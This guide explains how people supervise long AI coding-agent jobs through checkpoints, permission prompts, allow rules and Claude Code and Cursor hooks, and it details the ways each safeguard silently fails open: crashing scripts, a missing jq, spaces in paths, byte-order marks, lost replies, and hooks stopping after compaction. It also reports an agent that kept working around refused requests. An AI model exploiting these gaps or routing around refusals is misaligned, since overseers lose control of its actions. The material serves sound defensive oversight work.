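Suppose the agent spends five of its six hours on the contracts, at 45 seconds each, and one hour on the import code. An hour of its time costs much less than an hour of the supervisor's, so the 70-minute interval is the better starting point. Because reviewers miss errors in practice, the schedule below shortens the interval to an hour, or 80 contracts. The first stop comes after 20 contracts, before a misreading can spread. As before, comparing one value with the original takes ten seconds.

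| When work stops | What the supervisor checks | Time | If something is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The plan, including the meaning of each field, amendments, missing values and unreadable scans | 20 min | Send the plan back |
| After 20 contracts | All 50 fields in 3 contracts, and 6 important fields in the other 17 | 42 min | Correct the instructions and redo all 20 |
| After 100, 180, 260, 340 and 400 contracts | 6 fields in 10 contracts, including some from earlier batches | 10 min each | Return to the last saved state from before the error |
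| After the import code | A trial import of checked records into a copy of the database | 30 min | Correct the code and repeat the trial |
| Before the live import | The number of records, the list of unreadable contracts and a working backup | 10 min | Do not import |

The supervisor spends about two and a half hours on this schedule, compared with 55 hours for a complete check. Each later review takes ten minutes, as the formula assumes, because the sample stays the same size however large the batch is. These reviews are much more likely to find errors that recur than isolated ones. A random sample of ten contracts has about a 65% chance of including a wrong notice period if one contract in ten has one, but only about a 10% chance if one in a hundred does. The whole schedule covers fewer than 3% of the 20,000 values, so it will miss most isolated mistakes.

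The supervisor should change some of the six fields they check at each stop, or the agent could misread the other 44 for hours without anyone noticing. The review at contract 180 should also include a few contracts with missing values, because the compaction around contract 150 may have removed the rule about leaving those fields empty. Alternatively, the supervisor can start each batch in a new session with the full instructions, which makes compaction less likely.

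If the review at contract 260 finds invented notice periods, the supervisor should check earlier contracts for the same fault before choosing a saved state. If contract 160 has it, the state saved at 180 already contains it, and the work has to return to contract 100. Returning to a saved state doesn't help after the live import, so the supervisor should start the import personally.

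## What people catch when they approve actions one by one

Between the manual checkpoints in the contract schedule, the agent works for up to an hour without review. Permission prompts seem to provide the missing review, because a person decides on each action before it runs. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's Manual mode, the user can approve an action once or allow it from then on, and some read-only commands, such as listing a folder, run without a prompt. Writing 400 contract records one at a time would still produce about 400 prompts, and the import code would add more.

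### What a prompt shows and what it leaves out

A prompt typically shows the text of a command, or a file name and the proposed change. Suppose the agent asks to run "python import_records.py". To judge that request, the supervisor needs to know what the script does, which database it connects to, whether anyone can reverse the import, and whether the task calls for an import yet. The command contains none of this. The agent may have rewritten the script ten minutes ago, and the database name is probably in a settings file, so the prompt looks the same whether the script connects to the live database or the copy.

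People often look at only part of what a permission prompt shows. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. About 32% said they check which file a request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected.

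The effect of refusing a request can be just as uncertain. The same interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits the refusals were meant to set. A refusal blocks one tool call but does not change the agent's goal. If the supervisor refuses the import script, the agent may try to write to the database with a different command, and an allow rule might let that command run without a prompt.

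### A test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most direct measurement so far of how well people judge permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

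The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused six that the reviewer had allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
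|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a refusal or a block had been enough to stop a command, the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The reviewer alone caught 89.0%, so adding a person raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The gain is even smaller than people's low catch rate would suggest. If people and the reviewer had failed independently, people would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, but they refused only six. Although that count is small, it suggests that people and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands.

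People caught fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change. At one prompt per contract record and 45 seconds per contract, the supervisor would pass the fiftieth prompt within 40 minutes, and more than four hours of work on the contracts would remain.

Some of that fall may reflect differences between the testers who saw the dangerous command early and those who saw it late. Anthropic does not report how many saw it late, or whether its timing was random. If the people who clicked fastest were also the ones who got through 50 prompts, the late group would have included more testers who were careless from the start.

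### Objections to the test

Anthropic sells the automated reviewer that did better in the comparison, and it published the result in the announcement that made this reviewer the default. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot check whether they were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic believes. It also describes the participants inconsistently, as professional testers in the text and as developers in a chart caption.

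The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care too. It is hard to say which effect was stronger, but the gap is too wide for the first to explain alone. Even if people caught three times as many such commands when protecting their own work, they would catch only about 41% of them, less than half as many as the reviewer.

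The more serious limit is that the test covered only actions that are dangerous whatever the task is, such as a command that would wipe a disk. It did not measure how often people or the reviewer catch errors that depend on the details of the task, such as saving a notice period of 30 days when the contract gives 90. Anthropic also does not report the study's false alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that people and the reviewer each refused. That rate matters because a check that blocks every request would also catch every dangerous one.

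Data from real sessions gives Anthropic's claim some support. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was on the level of damaging a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was risky. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

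Outside criticism has been mild. The day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that people tire of confirming actions and found the comparison believable, but he pointed out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a file or web page. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently.

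The closest independent evidence comes from people outside the software industry supervising tasks other than coding. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused 59.6% of those seven, more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's test.

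Several differences could explain the gap. Unwanted actions made up 39% of the requests in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous request. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts each. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money, and participants had just answered questions about examples of spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. These conditions are close to ideal for noticing a problem, but participants still approved 40% of the unwanted actions. Twelve of the 34 participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. Participants also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required.

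### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. The controlled test makes that plausible, but the rate alone doesn't show it, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve those too.

Suppose one request in 100 should be refused. A user who judges every request correctly approves 99% of them. A user who catches only 13.6% of the bad requests, and never refuses a good one, approves 99.9%. The second user approves most of the bad requests, yet the two approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, which ordinary variation in the requests could easily hide.

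Figures from OpenAI suggest that such a high share of harmless requests is realistic. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them. The other 720 would have triggered an approval prompt in manual mode, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99%. A model that examined every request approved a larger share than Claude Code's users do. OpenAI is also describing its own product, and the two companies' prompts differ, but a reviewer can clearly read every request and still approve nearly all of them.

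The trend is just as ambiguous. In March 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 93%, and by August it was 97%. Users may have become more careless, or agents may have made fewer bad requests. The most demanding users may also have moved to another mode by August.

Approvals are also hard to judge because people disagree about which actions deserve a refusal. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two attentive people could therefore have noticeably different approval rates on the same session.

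Reviewing time is a better signal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's actions become more complex. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. If the purchasing supervisor's reviews drop from eight seconds at the start to one second by the two-hundredth prompt, part of the drop is harmless, because familiar requests take less time to read. But if an unfamiliar request to run the import script also gets one second, the supervisor probably didn't read it.

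### Rules that remove the prompt altogether

Allow rules let commands run without an approval prompt, so users have no chance to catch mistakes in those commands before they run. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python or Node, which in practice permits nearly as much.

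Rules that permit practically anything are common, but Anthropic's wording leaves open whether those percentages refer to all active users or only to users with a rule. If they refer to all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad. If they refer only to users with a rule, about half of those users did, which would be roughly a quarter of all users.

Many users go further than writing rules. Anthropic reports that 62% had either used the mode that skips all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

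Data from other companies show a similar pattern. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex agent with its protections switched off. UpGuard, a company that sells security products, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. SecurityBrief reported that one in five of these developers had allowed unrestricted file deletion. People who publish their settings may be less cautious than average, and UpGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, though it does not sell coding agents.

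The 13.6% catch rate is too optimistic for a user with a broad rule that lets Python commands run without approval. If the agent runs a Python script that deletes the original PDFs, no prompt appears, so the user can't refuse it.

Supervisors can limit the damage by combining rules. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that force a prompt, then allow rules, and applies the first match. The purchasing department could therefore allow Python in general and still force a prompt for the import script. However, this order also prevents a narrow allow rule from creating an exception to a broad deny rule. Rules also match the text of a command rather than its effect. If the agent copies the import code into a new script with a different name, the general permission for Python lets it run without a prompt.

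### What developers say about their own approvals

The survey by Wu and colleagues compared how developers review code with how they approve actions. The researchers collected 583 submissions in August and September 2026, mostly through social media and referrals, and kept 203. They excluded 251 because the respondents finished too quickly, and others for reasons such as duplicate answers or failed attention checks. Five submissions identified themselves as coming from bots or language models. The strict screening probably removed some honest answers, but the main results went in the same direction among respondents recruited separately through a paid research platform.

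Sixty-four percent of the developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Approving without close review can be reasonable when an action is familiar and low-risk, and the survey could not separate those approvals from careless ones. But familiarity does not easily explain the 21% who often let agents read secrets this way.

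Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful when approving actions. Among those who carefully read most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers can reread code later, but when an approval prompt interrupts their other work, they have to predict what a command will do. A command can also do harm that never appears in the code, such as by sending a file to an outside server.

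Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were not more careful either. Among them, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, and the association remained. The survey recorded everything at one moment, so it can't show whether learning about incidents makes people careless, but it offers little support for circulating frightening stories to fix sloppy approvals. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review, for six of the seven types of action.

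Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines that a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve without scrutiny four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Careful people may simply be more likely to inspect diffs and to scrutinize sensitive actions. Wu and colleagues suggest that diffs may instead help by giving people something concrete to check.

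Salerno and colleagues' respondents described themselves as more careful. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. More than three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which should include the most dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of such commands. The people and settings differed, but the contrast is large enough to make self-reported care a poor guide to how much protection prompts provide.

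Interviewees explained why their attention fades. One complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Another worried about permissions at first, then noticed the requests all looked alike and "stopped caring". Someone with three hours to deliver a piece of work stopped reading anything.

### Habituation and rare targets

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) reports brain scans of people who viewed computer security warnings repeatedly. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. It fell more slowly when the warning's appearance changed each time. Permission prompts have the same frame and buttons each time, and usually the same right answer,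 so people are likely to habituate to them too. However, the scans measured how strongly the brain responded, not whether people made worse decisions.

People heed some kinds of warning much more than others. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed about 25 million warnings shown by Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but they clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. Design accounts for some of that difference. Another likely reason is that certificate warnings often appeared on safe sites, which taught people to expect false alarms. This problem is worse for permission prompts, because nearly all of them concern harmless actions.

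Rare targets are also easy to miss even when people are looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures of other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner.

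Some of those misses are slips of the hand, in which people press the usual key and notice their mistake at once. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back an answer, most of the additional misses disappeared. A permission prompt doesn't allow this, since an approved command starts immediately. Someone who realises half a second too late that the command deletes the originals can recover them only if there is a backup.

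Rarity alone probably cannot explain Anthropic's result. The people searching for tools knew what they were looking for and had no other task, and they found 70% of the rare ones. The testers were trying to finish a coding task, and nobody had asked them to look for dangerous commands. A supervisor who answers prompts while doing other work is in much the same position as the testers.

### What makes a prompt worth reading

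If attention falls with repetition, people should get fewer prompts. A sandbox is a safer way to achieve this than an allow rule, because it limits what an action can affect, while an allow rule removes the prompt without reducing the danger. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox made prompts unnecessary for 93% of actions. If the contract agent can write only to its output folder, the supervisor has no reason to approve 400 new records one by one.

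Showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them better at catching unwanted actions. Yan also tested a design in which a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the person, including all seven unwanted ones. These participants refused 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the 59.6% refused by people who saw all 18 requests. In another design, participants first wrote their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts on average and approved 67% of the unwanted actions among them. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study was not designed to test this.

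These sessions had at most 18 prompts, so they provide little evidence about what happens after the fiftieth. Cutting prompts from 400 to five might help even if cutting them from 18 to 10 does not, because with only five the supervisor would never get into the habit of approving. *Oversight Has a Capacity* makes a similar argument by contrasting a check that interrupts the supervisor five times a day with one that does so 500 times, but these figures are illustrative.

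A useful prompt should also cover only one action and specify what that action will affect. A request to delete "temporary files", for example, should list the files or at least give their number. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating the refusal of a single action from the refusal of a whole approach. With a plain "deny" button, a supervisor can say "do not run this script" but not "do not write to the live database by any means". Until products offer that choice, the supervisor can type the broader instruction after refusing, and should also withhold the database password in case the agent ignores it.

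Most importantly, the prompt should show the consequences of an action. Salerno and colleagues suggest that it state whether the user can undo the action and how, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. Wu and colleagues propose a preview of what an action will change, but they leave open whether it would help, because it might make people more confident without improving their decisions. Yan's participants had plain descriptions of every action and still approved many that nobody had requested. Commercial products still need improvement. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

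For the contracts, the approval prompt could replace "run python import_records.py" with "Add 388 records to the live supplier database. Restoring saved files will not remove them. Last database backup: 14:10." The software should take the record count and database name from the script's actual input and settings. If the agent wrote the description and had mistaken the live database for the copy, the prompt would contain the same mistake in reassuring language.

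A team can use Anthropic's method to test whether its approval prompts still work. The software occasionally replaces a harmless request with a dangerous one, records the supervisor's answer and never runs the dangerous command. Approving one could be a slip, but a supervisor who approves three in a month is not providing the protection the team assumes. The software should reveal each test immediately afterwards so that nobody investigates a fake attack.

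## Setting up hooks and finding out when they do not run

A hook applies the same rule to the four-hundredth file edit as to the first, so it suits repetitive checks that people stop paying attention to. But when a hook breaks, the agent's software usually carries on, and the supervisor may see nothing unusual. Anyone who relies on a hook needs to know what the software does when the hook fails and have a way to detect the failure.

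### From event to decision

Suppose the purchasing department keeps its 400 PDFs in a folder called "originals" and wants a hook that stops the agent from changing them. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes the parts this hook needs in Claude Code.

The event determines when the hook runs. Claude Code has more than 30 events, including the start of a session, the end of a response, and the moments before and after each tool call. The department would choose PreToolUse, which comes after the model has requested a tool call but before the software carries it out.

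The matcher limits the hook to certain tools. With the matcher "Edit|Write", the hook runs only for the Edit and Write tools. Matchers are case-sensitive, so "edit" would match neither.

The handler is the program that makes the decision, usually a short script, but it can also be a web service or a language model. Claude Code sends it a description of the tool call in JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields include the tool's name, an identifier for the call, and the tool's input, which for an edit contains the file path.

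The handler gives its decision as an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, or as JSON. If the handler blocks a tool call, Claude Code cancels the call and passes the reason to the model. If it neither blocks nor approves the call, the usual permission checks still apply. When several hooks match the same call, Claude Code runs them all and applies the strictest decision. A block normally holds even in the mode that skips every permission prompt.

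Hooks can block an action only on some events. A PostToolUse hook runs after the action, so it can only send the model a message. The hook that counts the 50 fields is a PostToolUse hook, so it can't prevent an incomplete record, but the agent can correct the record immediately.

A hook on the Stop event runs when the model finishes responding, and if it blocks the stop, the agent goes back to work. The department could use one to keep the agent working until the output folder holds 400 entries. If the hook blocks eight times in a row without a tool call in between, Claude Code overrides it, which prevents an endless loop over an unreadable contract.

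A PreCompact hook can block context compaction. A SessionStart hook runs again after each compaction, though it can't block anything. Claude Code adds the text this hook prints to the model's context, so the department could use it to restore the rule about leaving missing fields empty.

The same exit code can have different effects at different events. Exit code 2 blocks a tool call at PreToolUse, but Claude Code ignores it at PermissionRequest, the event for calls that need a permission decision. A hook for that event has to return its refusal as JSON. A script that blocks calls at PreToolUse may therefore stop blocking them if someone moves it unchanged to PermissionRequest.

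### What happens when the hook itself fails

In Claude Code, only exit code 2 blocks an action. Exit code 0 means success, and any other code normally counts as an error that does not stop the action. Most programs return 1 when they fail, so a protective script that crashes will usually fail open (the action goes ahead) rather than fail closed (the action is stopped).

A hook that takes too long also fails open by default. Claude Code gives a script ten minutes, then cancels it, discards its output and lets the tool call continue. A shorter limit is more convenient, but it makes a stalled hook harder to spot. If a hook stalled on all 400 contract records, the ten-minute limit would add almost 67 hours to the session, and the supervisor would surely notice. A five-second limit would add only 33 minutes.

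Since version 2.1.295, users can make a script or web-service hook fail closed by setting "onFailure" to "block". For a PreToolUse hook, the outcomes are:

| What happens to the hook | Tool call by default | Tool call with "onFailure" set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with 0 and prints nothing | Continues | Continues |
| Exits with 0 and prints a valid refusal | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exits with 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
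| Exits with 1 or another code, without valid JSON | Continues | Blocked |
| Cannot start | Continues | Blocked |
| Exceeds its time limit | Continues | Blocked |
| Exits with 0 but prints broken JSON | Continues | Blocked |

"Continues" means the call goes on to the permission checks. In Manual mode, a person may still see a prompt. If an allow rule covers the call, it runs immediately.

Failing open is sensible for a hook that formats code, because a broken formatter shouldn't halt six hours of work. Failing closed is better for the hook that protects the original PDFs. A fault at the tenth contract may then hold up the session until someone returns, so the supervisor should also arrange to be notified.

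The default response to a failed hook can depend on what else is installed on the computer. On Windows machines without Git Bash, which runs Unix-style commands, a failed PreToolUse script can block the tool call instead of letting it through. Anthropic warns that a guard written for PowerShell, Windows' own command language, stops blocking calls when it fails once someone installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash. Setting "onFailure" explicitly prevents this change.

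Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, works similarly. Its hooks run at events such as preToolUse and beforeShellExecution, and a script refuses an action by returning the permission "deny" in JSON. These hooks can also fail open when the reply is faulty. *beforeShellExecution hook*, a bug report on Cursor's forum about version 2.5.17 on macOS, describes a hook that exited with code 0 but returned invalid JSON, and Cursor ran the command. Cursor confirmed the fault in a reply and called failing open the wrong default for security hooks. The user solved the problem by building the JSON with a standard tool instead of pasting the command's text into it.

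Cursor also has a "failClosed" setting, which should block the action if the hook cannot start or returns invalid JSON, according to *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, another report on the forum. But neither product's setting helps when a script mishandles its own error and then returns a normal answer, because the software detects no failure.

### A protective script that can let everything through

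Anthropic's script for blocking edits to protected files, protect-files.sh, can fail in this way. It reads the JSON description of the edit and uses jq, a separate program that extracts fields from JSON, to store the file's path in a variable. It then checks whether the path contains ".env" (a file that often holds passwords), "package-lock.json" or ".git/". If so, the script prints a message and exits with 2. Otherwise it reaches its last line and exits with 0.

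If jq is not installed, the protection disappears:

1. The agent asks to edit .env, and Claude Code starts the script.
2. The script calls jq. The shell can't find it, prints an error and moves on to the next line, because nothing in the script tells it to stop.
3. The variable that should hold the path is now empty.
4. An empty path contains none of the three patterns, so the script finds no match.
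5. The script exits with 0, and the edit continues.

Claude Code cannot distinguish this from an edit to a harmless file. Setting "onFailure" to "block" makes no difference, because exit code 0 is not a failure. The model doesn't receive the shell's error message, and the supervisor can see it only in the debug log, which users have to switch on.

Anthropic tells readers to install jq, but the script never checks that it is installed. The simplest fix is for the script to exit with code 2 whenever the path is empty, since every file edit should have a path. This also catches other causes of an empty path, such as an update that renames the field.

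The script also blocks files it should allow, because it looks for each pattern anywhere in the path. The pattern ".env" blocks edits to "settings.environment.json" and to ".env.example", which teams commonly share because it contains only placeholders. If the department used the pattern "originals" for its PDFs, the agent could not write "output/originals-index.json". Comparing the start of the path with the full location of the protected folder would avoid this.

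False alarms are easier to notice than missed edits, because the agent receives a message and the work stalls. But false alarms can still weaken the protection. Claude Code can't switch off a single hook while keeping it in the settings, so a user tired of one overcautious hook may disable them all.

### Hooks that never start

Most evidence about broken hooks comes from users' bug reports. These show how hooks can fail but not how often, because people whose hooks work have no reason to file a report and nobody counts the sessions without hook failures. Some of the best-known cases are documented mainly in second-hand accounts.

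Mercer's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?* describes one of these, issue 81458 in Claude Code's public issue tracker. Eleven PreToolUse hooks failed to run 6,865 times in a single session, and the tool calls went ahead each time. The project's path contained a space, and the settings did not put the path in quotation marks. If a folder were called "Supplier Contracts", for example, the shell would treat "Supplier" as the end of the program's name, find no such program and return exit code 127.

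The usual checks would not have revealed the fault. Claude Code's list of hooks still showed all eleven, because it shows the hooks in the settings, whether or not they have run. According to Mercer, a script can also exist, have the right permissions and work when run by hand, yet fail in this way inside Claude Code.

"Mercer" is a pen name used by staff at Aident, a company that sells software for connecting agents to other services. The account omits the version of Claude Code and whether the issue is still open. Its explanation is still credible because it matches Anthropic's documentation of how the shell splits paths and how Claude Code treats exit code 127. Anthropic recommends configuring hooks to pass the script's path as one unit, so that spaces do not split it. In versions with the "onFailure" option, setting it to "block" would have stopped the first tool call and exposed the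 fault.

A hook may also be missing because the session runs on a different machine. Claude Code sessions in the cloud do not read the settings file in the user's home folder. A hook that the supervisor defines only in that file can pass every test on a laptop and be absent when the six-hour job runs in the cloud.

Theory Delta's *Claude Code hooks fire unreliably* (2026) lists issue 6305, in which hooks before and after tool calls sometimes did not run and produced no error. The issue was still open when Theory Delta last checked in April 2026. Theory Delta also reports its own tests, but these are hard to rely on because it attributes them to version 2.2.19, while Anthropic's more recent documentation still refers to 2.1 versions.

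### Hooks that run but do not block

In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a Cursor user wanted the agent to work unsupervised for long periods without reading a folder that belonged to another coding agent. In August 2026, using version 2026.08.11 of Cursor's command-line program on Windows, the user set up hooks to refuse access to the folder and turned on "failClosed". The agent read the folder anyway. The hook script refused a sample request when the user ran it by hand, so the user concluded that Cursor had never started the script.

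In fact, the hook had run. A reply on behalf of Cursor explained that, on Windows, the program put an invisible character, called a byte-order mark, before the JSON it sent. The script could not read this input, so its error handling returned "allow". The manual test had passed because the sample request lacked that character.

After the user changed the script to remove the character, the agent reported that a hook had blocked it. Cursor knew about the fault but gave no date for a permanent fix. Until then, hooks could have allowed everything for any Windows user whose script handled errors the same way.

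A hook can also give the right answer without Cursor receiving it. *Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly* describes this failure in Cursor 3.11.19 on Linux. When the agent made many shell calls at once and the hook answered almost instantly, Cursor sometimes received only part of the answer, or none. It then ran commands that the hook had refused. Cursor's log showed exit code 0, as it would for a working hook.

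Some users have a start-up file that prints a greeting whenever a shell opens. If the greeting comes before a hook's JSON refusal, Claude Code treats all the output as plain text and ignores the refusal. The session shows no error, and "onFailure" does not help because plain text does not count as a failure. A script can avoid this problem by refusing with exit code 2, which blocks the call whatever the script prints.

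### Hooks that stop partway through a session

The most worrying report for long sessions is issue 25655, which Theory Delta summarises. Hooks from a plugin, an add-on package for Claude Code, ran 347 times before the session's context was compacted and never ran again, so a test at the start of the session would have missed the failure.

The issue was closed as "not planned", which does not mean the fault was fixed. Theory Delta last checked this in April 2026, and Claude Code has changed a great deal since. The report concerns hooks from plugins, so it does not show that hooks in an ordinary settings file stop after compaction. The supervisor of a long session should still test for this, because if the hooks did stop, the contract job would run without them for several hours from around contract 150.

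Editing the settings during a session carries a similar risk. In *Hooks intermittently non-functional on Windows*, a Cursor hook worked until the user changed the file that defined it. According to the reply, Cursor may have stopped detecting changes to that file. The user then got the hooks to load again by changing the command that started them, but they produced no output, even though each returned exit code 0. Cursor was passing them the project path in Unix format, which Windows could not use.

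### Tools that the hook does not cover

Even a working hook does not run if the agent uses a tool that its matcher leaves out. The matcher "Edit|Write" leaves out shell commands and NotebookEdit, Claude Code's tool for changing notebooks that mix code and text. It also leaves out file-writing tools from external servers, because their names include the server's name and so do not match.

Which commands a hook covers can change between versions. Claude Code's Monitor tool can start shell commands, but hooks that match Bash, the ordinary shell tool, have applied to those commands only since version 2.1.314. The same settings therefore provide less protection in earlier versions.

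Anthropic suggests several ways to close such gaps. A Stop hook can check for changed files each time the agent finishes responding, and a FileChanged hook runs when a particular file changes, whichever program changed it. Both run after the change, so they can detect damage but not prevent it. To protect the PDFs, the department should also use the sandbox to give the agent read-only access to the folder. The hook is then a second layer of protection, and its message gives the agent the reason it can't make the edit.

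### Testing a hook inside the session

A test needs one action that the hook must block, which would go through if the hook never ran, and one that it must allow, which would be refused if the hook blocked everything.

For the contracts, the supervisor can put a harmless file called hook-test.txt in the "originals" folder and another in the output folder. At the start of the session, the supervisor asks the agent to use its editing tool to add a line to each file. The file in the output folder should change and the one in "originals" should not. The supervisor should open both files rather than rely on the agent's account of what changed.

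To confirm that the hook works, the supervisor has to find its refusal message in the session. An unchanged file is not enough, since the agent may have followed instructions to leave the originals alone, or the sandbox or an automated reviewer may have stopped the edit. If the message is missing, the test has not reached the hook, and the supervisor can repeat the test in a practice folder where nothing else would block the edit.

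The request must also go through the agent, because running the script by hand shows only that its rule works on a sample, as the Cursor user discovered. Mercer recommends testing through Claude Code with a harmless action that matches the hook's rule, and never with a real destructive command.

The same Cursor user also suggested having a session-start hook add a unique phrase to the agent's context. If the agent can't repeat the phrase, the hook's output has not arrived. This check takes a few seconds, but it tests only that hook, not the ones that block edits.

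The supervisor should repeat the two test edits after every compaction. Claude Code's SessionStart hook can add a reminder that the test is due, but it can't carry out the test, because a hook can't make the agent's tool calls. Even the reminder may not work in Cursor, where a user reports in *SessionStart hook should fire after compact* that the session-start hook does not appear to run again after compaction. A reminder that depends on a hook could also fail together with the hooks it is meant to test.

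A simpler solution is to include the two edits in every scheduled review. In the contract schedule, if the hooks stopped around contract 150, the supervisor would find out at the contract 180 review. About 30 contracts would have gone through without hooks, and the supervisor could check the originals for changes straight away. Waiting until the end of the job would leave 250 contracts unprotected.

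A hook also needs a new test after any update to the agent's software, a plugin, the script or a program such as jq. Recording the version numbers with each test result helps the supervisor see what changed if the hook later fails. For a job lasting several days, it is safer to postpone updates until the work is finished.

When first setting up a hook, the supervisor should also break it on purpose in a practice project. Anthropic suggests pointing the settings to a script that does not exist and asking the agent to list a folder. If "onFailure" works, Claude Code blocks the command and names the missing file. The supervisor can repeat this in a folder with a space in its name and on a machine without jq. These tests show only that the software runs the hook and acts on its result, not that the hook's rule is the right one.

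### Counting hook records against tool calls

Tests at the start and at each review leave long stretches untested and are unlikely to catch a fault that affects only a few calls. If a hook misses one call in 100 at random, a single test has a 1% chance of finding the problem. Across 400 edits, the chance of at least one miss is about 98%. The real tool calls are therefore a better test, provided that someone can tell afterwards whether the hook ran for each one.

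Each time the hook runs, it should log the time, the tool call's identifier, the path it read and its decision. Claude Code includes the identifier in the JSON it sends to the hook. It also stores a transcript of the session, which lists the agent's tool calls. A small program can then compare the transcript with the log to find tool calls that the hook did not record.

If an edit appears in the transcript but not in the log, the hook did not run for it. If a log entry has no path, the hook ran but could not read its input. If the hook refused a call that nevertheless succeeded, the refusal did not reach the program running the agent. Counting log entries would not reveal the last two problems, because the total would be correct.

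| Fault | Test at session start | Comparison of log and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Space in the path to the script | Finds it | Finds it: no log entries |
| Missing jq or a byte-order mark | Finds it | Finds it: entries without a path |
| Fast answers that are sometimes lost | Probably misses it | Finds it: refused calls that succeeded |
| Hooks stop after compaction | Misses it | Finds it: entries end |
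| Agent uses a tool outside the matcher | Finds it only if the test uses that tool | Finds it only if the comparison includes that tool |

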